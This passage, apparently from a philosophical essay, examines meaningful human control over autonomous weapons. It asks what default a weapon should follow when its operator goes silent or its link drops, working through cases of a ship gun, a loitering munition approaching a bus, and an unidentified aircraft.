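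An operator's presence is not enough for control, since an operator might press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. A commander can exercise control at a distance by planning, so a person does not have to decide shortly before each attack, although the philosopher Peter Asaro and others have argued otherwise. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing targeting procedures guarantee control, because commanders may overestimate a weapon or may not feel that its actions are their own.

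Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss countdowns, but their tracking condition provides a test for whether an operator's silence is compatible with control. It is compatible only if someone or something would have stopped the attack had the facts been different. Suppose that, under a veto scheme, children walk up to the target before the countdown ends. An attentive operator would veto the attack, so whether it goes ahead depends on whether children are there. If the operator is unconscious, the weapon attacks with or without the children there, unless its own software recognises them.

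Aborting by default does not automatically pass this test either. A gun that holds fire after every unanswered prompt will do so even when a missile is about to kill the crew, so it does not respond to a strong reason to fire. The tracking condition favours a system that can still respond to the most important facts after the operator stops responding. For a ship, that may be a gun that keeps measuring a contact's speed, course and height. If a munition's software cannot detect the most important facts, such as who is in a vehicle, aborting at least gives weight to the reason not to kill civilians.

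A good test record does not prove that a weapon responds to the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It classified new pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a munition that turned away from every bus in testing might have been responding to their colour.

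The tracing condition shifts attention to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a commander who leaves one exhausted officer to supervise a gun shares responsibility if that officer fails to respond. Control can also be lost through a misunderstanding. Suppose the designers know that their software treats a lost link as permission to proceed, but expect commanders to take responsibility for using it, while the commanders believe that the weapon aborts when the link is lost. Then no one person both knows what the weapon will do and feels responsible for it, even though it works as designed.

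The account leaves open whose reasons a weapon should respond to and how reliably. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified general system properties that would put the two conditions into practice. Meeting the conditions does not make an attack right. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants, and uses it anyway, controls the weapon and is to blame for the result.

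### A ship with an unconscious watch officer

Suppose an anti-ship missile is approaching, the ship's gun is awaiting approval to fire, and an earlier explosion has knocked the watch officer unconscious. Nobody else can reach the console in time.

Aborting may be irreversible here, because the crew may die before there is a second chance to fire. The duty to protect them is as strong as it can be, and if the contact is a missile, shooting it down kills nobody. A person should still make the decision, but the captain could have done so beforehand. Officers do lose consciousness in battle, so a captain can foresee this and order the gun to fire if nobody answers. If the captain has given that order and no aircraft are nearby, the gun should fire.

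The answer changes if the captain required approval because friendly jets were landing on a nearby carrier. The captain wanted a person to check every contact, and that check is just as necessary after the officer is injured. A gun that switched itself to automatic would override the captain's decision. Instead, the gun should sound an alarm, pass the proposal to every other console, and hold fire if no one answers, although the crew may die as a result. A captain who finds that risk unacceptable can order a different default before the battle.

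### A bus that appears as the link drops

A loitering munition is diving on a truck that the operator approved as a target when the road was empty. A bus enters the camera's view just as the link fails, so the operator may not have seen it.

All three claims for aborting apply. Another munition can probably find the truck later. The operator chose to attack a truck on an empty road and has not decided whether to attack it with a bus beside it. The munition belongs to the operator's force, which has a duty, like the poisoner's, to prevent the harm it has set in motion.

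The case for proceeding is weak because the truck threatens nobody in the next few minutes. A directive might require the munition to complete its dive if the link fails, but it does not cover the bus if whoever wrote it was thinking only of empty roads. If the writer did consider buses and chose to have the dive continue anyway, then a person made the decision, but it still needs a justification.

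The case is harder if the truck is a rocket launcher about to fire on a barracks. Many ethical accounts of war, like the law, allow an attack that will foreseeably kill bystanders if it is not aimed at them and their deaths are not out of proportion to what it achieves. Somebody therefore has to weigh the passengers' lives against the soldiers', and the operator had no chance to do so. Unless a commander considered such a case beforehand, the munition should still turn away, even though soldiers may die.

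Aborting also protects the passengers more reliably, because a munition that turns away whenever its link fails does not have to detect the bus. One that continues unless it detects civilians must identify the bus during a steep dive. Either way, the munition needs room to turn. Three seconds from impact at 100 km/h, it is about 80 metres from the truck, and turning away could send it into the bus.

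### An unidentified aircraft near a base

An aircraft that does not answer its radio is flying towards an air base where 150 people work. It could be carrying a bomb that would kill them all, or it could be an airliner with 150 people on board and a failed radio. The operator has not responded to the system's proposal to fire.

Either error would kill the same number of people and could not be undone, so reversibility favours neither choice. The commander has a duty to protect the base, but soldiers have accepted some risk of attack and airline passengers have not. If the two possibilities are equally likely, firing and holding fire each lead to an expected 75 deaths. Kamm describes a bystander who could divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track with five others. The bystander should leave it alone, because diverting it would save nobody overall and would make the bystander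 a killer. At even odds, the same reasoning favours holding fire.

The argument that doing harm is worse than allowing it becomes less persuasive as the evidence of an attack grows. If there is a 90 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile, the expected toll is 15 passenger deaths from firing and 135 deaths at the base from holding fire. Someone who would still hold fire for this reason must believe that doing harm is more than nine times as bad as allowing it.

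The reason for the operator's silence is especially important here. A system that fires when the time runs out may attack despite the doubts of an operator who has studied the aircraft and cannot decide, or it may act on the silence of an operator who has fainted, which is no evidence about the aircraft. There is usually time to investigate. An aircraft 50 km away, flying at 200 metres per second, takes more than four minutes to arrive, which is long enough to alert a second officer, call air traffic control or redirect a fighter already in the air. If those efforts produce no answer and no further evidence of an attack, the base's weapons should hold fire.

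### Three possible dividing lines

A simpler policy would be to proceed in defence and abort in attack. It gives plausible answers for the missile and the bus, but not for the unidentified aircraft. Shooting the aircraft down is defence if it carries a bomb, but if it is an airliner, the base would kill 150 people who threatened nobody. The crews that shot down the British Tornado and Iran Air Flight 655 believed they were defending themselves. The policy would also treat a strike on a rocket launcher as an attack, even if the launcher was about to fire on a barracks.

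Another possible default is to proceed against objects and abort against people. But this rule fails to protect people whenever the software mistakes their aircraft or vehicle for an unoccupied object, as Patriot's did with the Tornado. Crewed vehicles such as tanks are also a problem, because counting them as objects permits a large share of the killing in war, while counting them as people leaves little to attack besides missiles, drones and empty equipment.

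Prior authorisation fits best with a distinction between circumstances that a commander foresaw and those that nobody foresaw. Under Devitt's scheme, a weapon would compare what it senses with the conditions in its directive and identify any difference, but it can identify only differences that its sensors and software can detect. If it does not recognise the bus, it will find no difference from the empty road that the commander expected.

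Whether a harm counts as foreseen also depends on how it is described. Commanders know that buses use roads, but they do not foresee a particular bus on a particular road at 10:42. Almost any accident can therefore be called foreseen if the description is broad enough, or unforeseen if it is narrow enough. A harm may also be unjustified even if the commander clearly foresaw it. A commander who expected the bus and authorised the attack anyway may be more to blame than one who failed to think of it.

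Unforeseen circumstances sometimes favour proceeding. An enemy may fire a new type of missile that matches nothing in the gun's library, and the crew would still want the gun to fire. A directive therefore needs a default instruction for situations it does not otherwise cover. A captain in an empty ocean could order the gun to fire at anything fast, low and closing on the ship, while a commander sending a munition over a road could order it to turn away.
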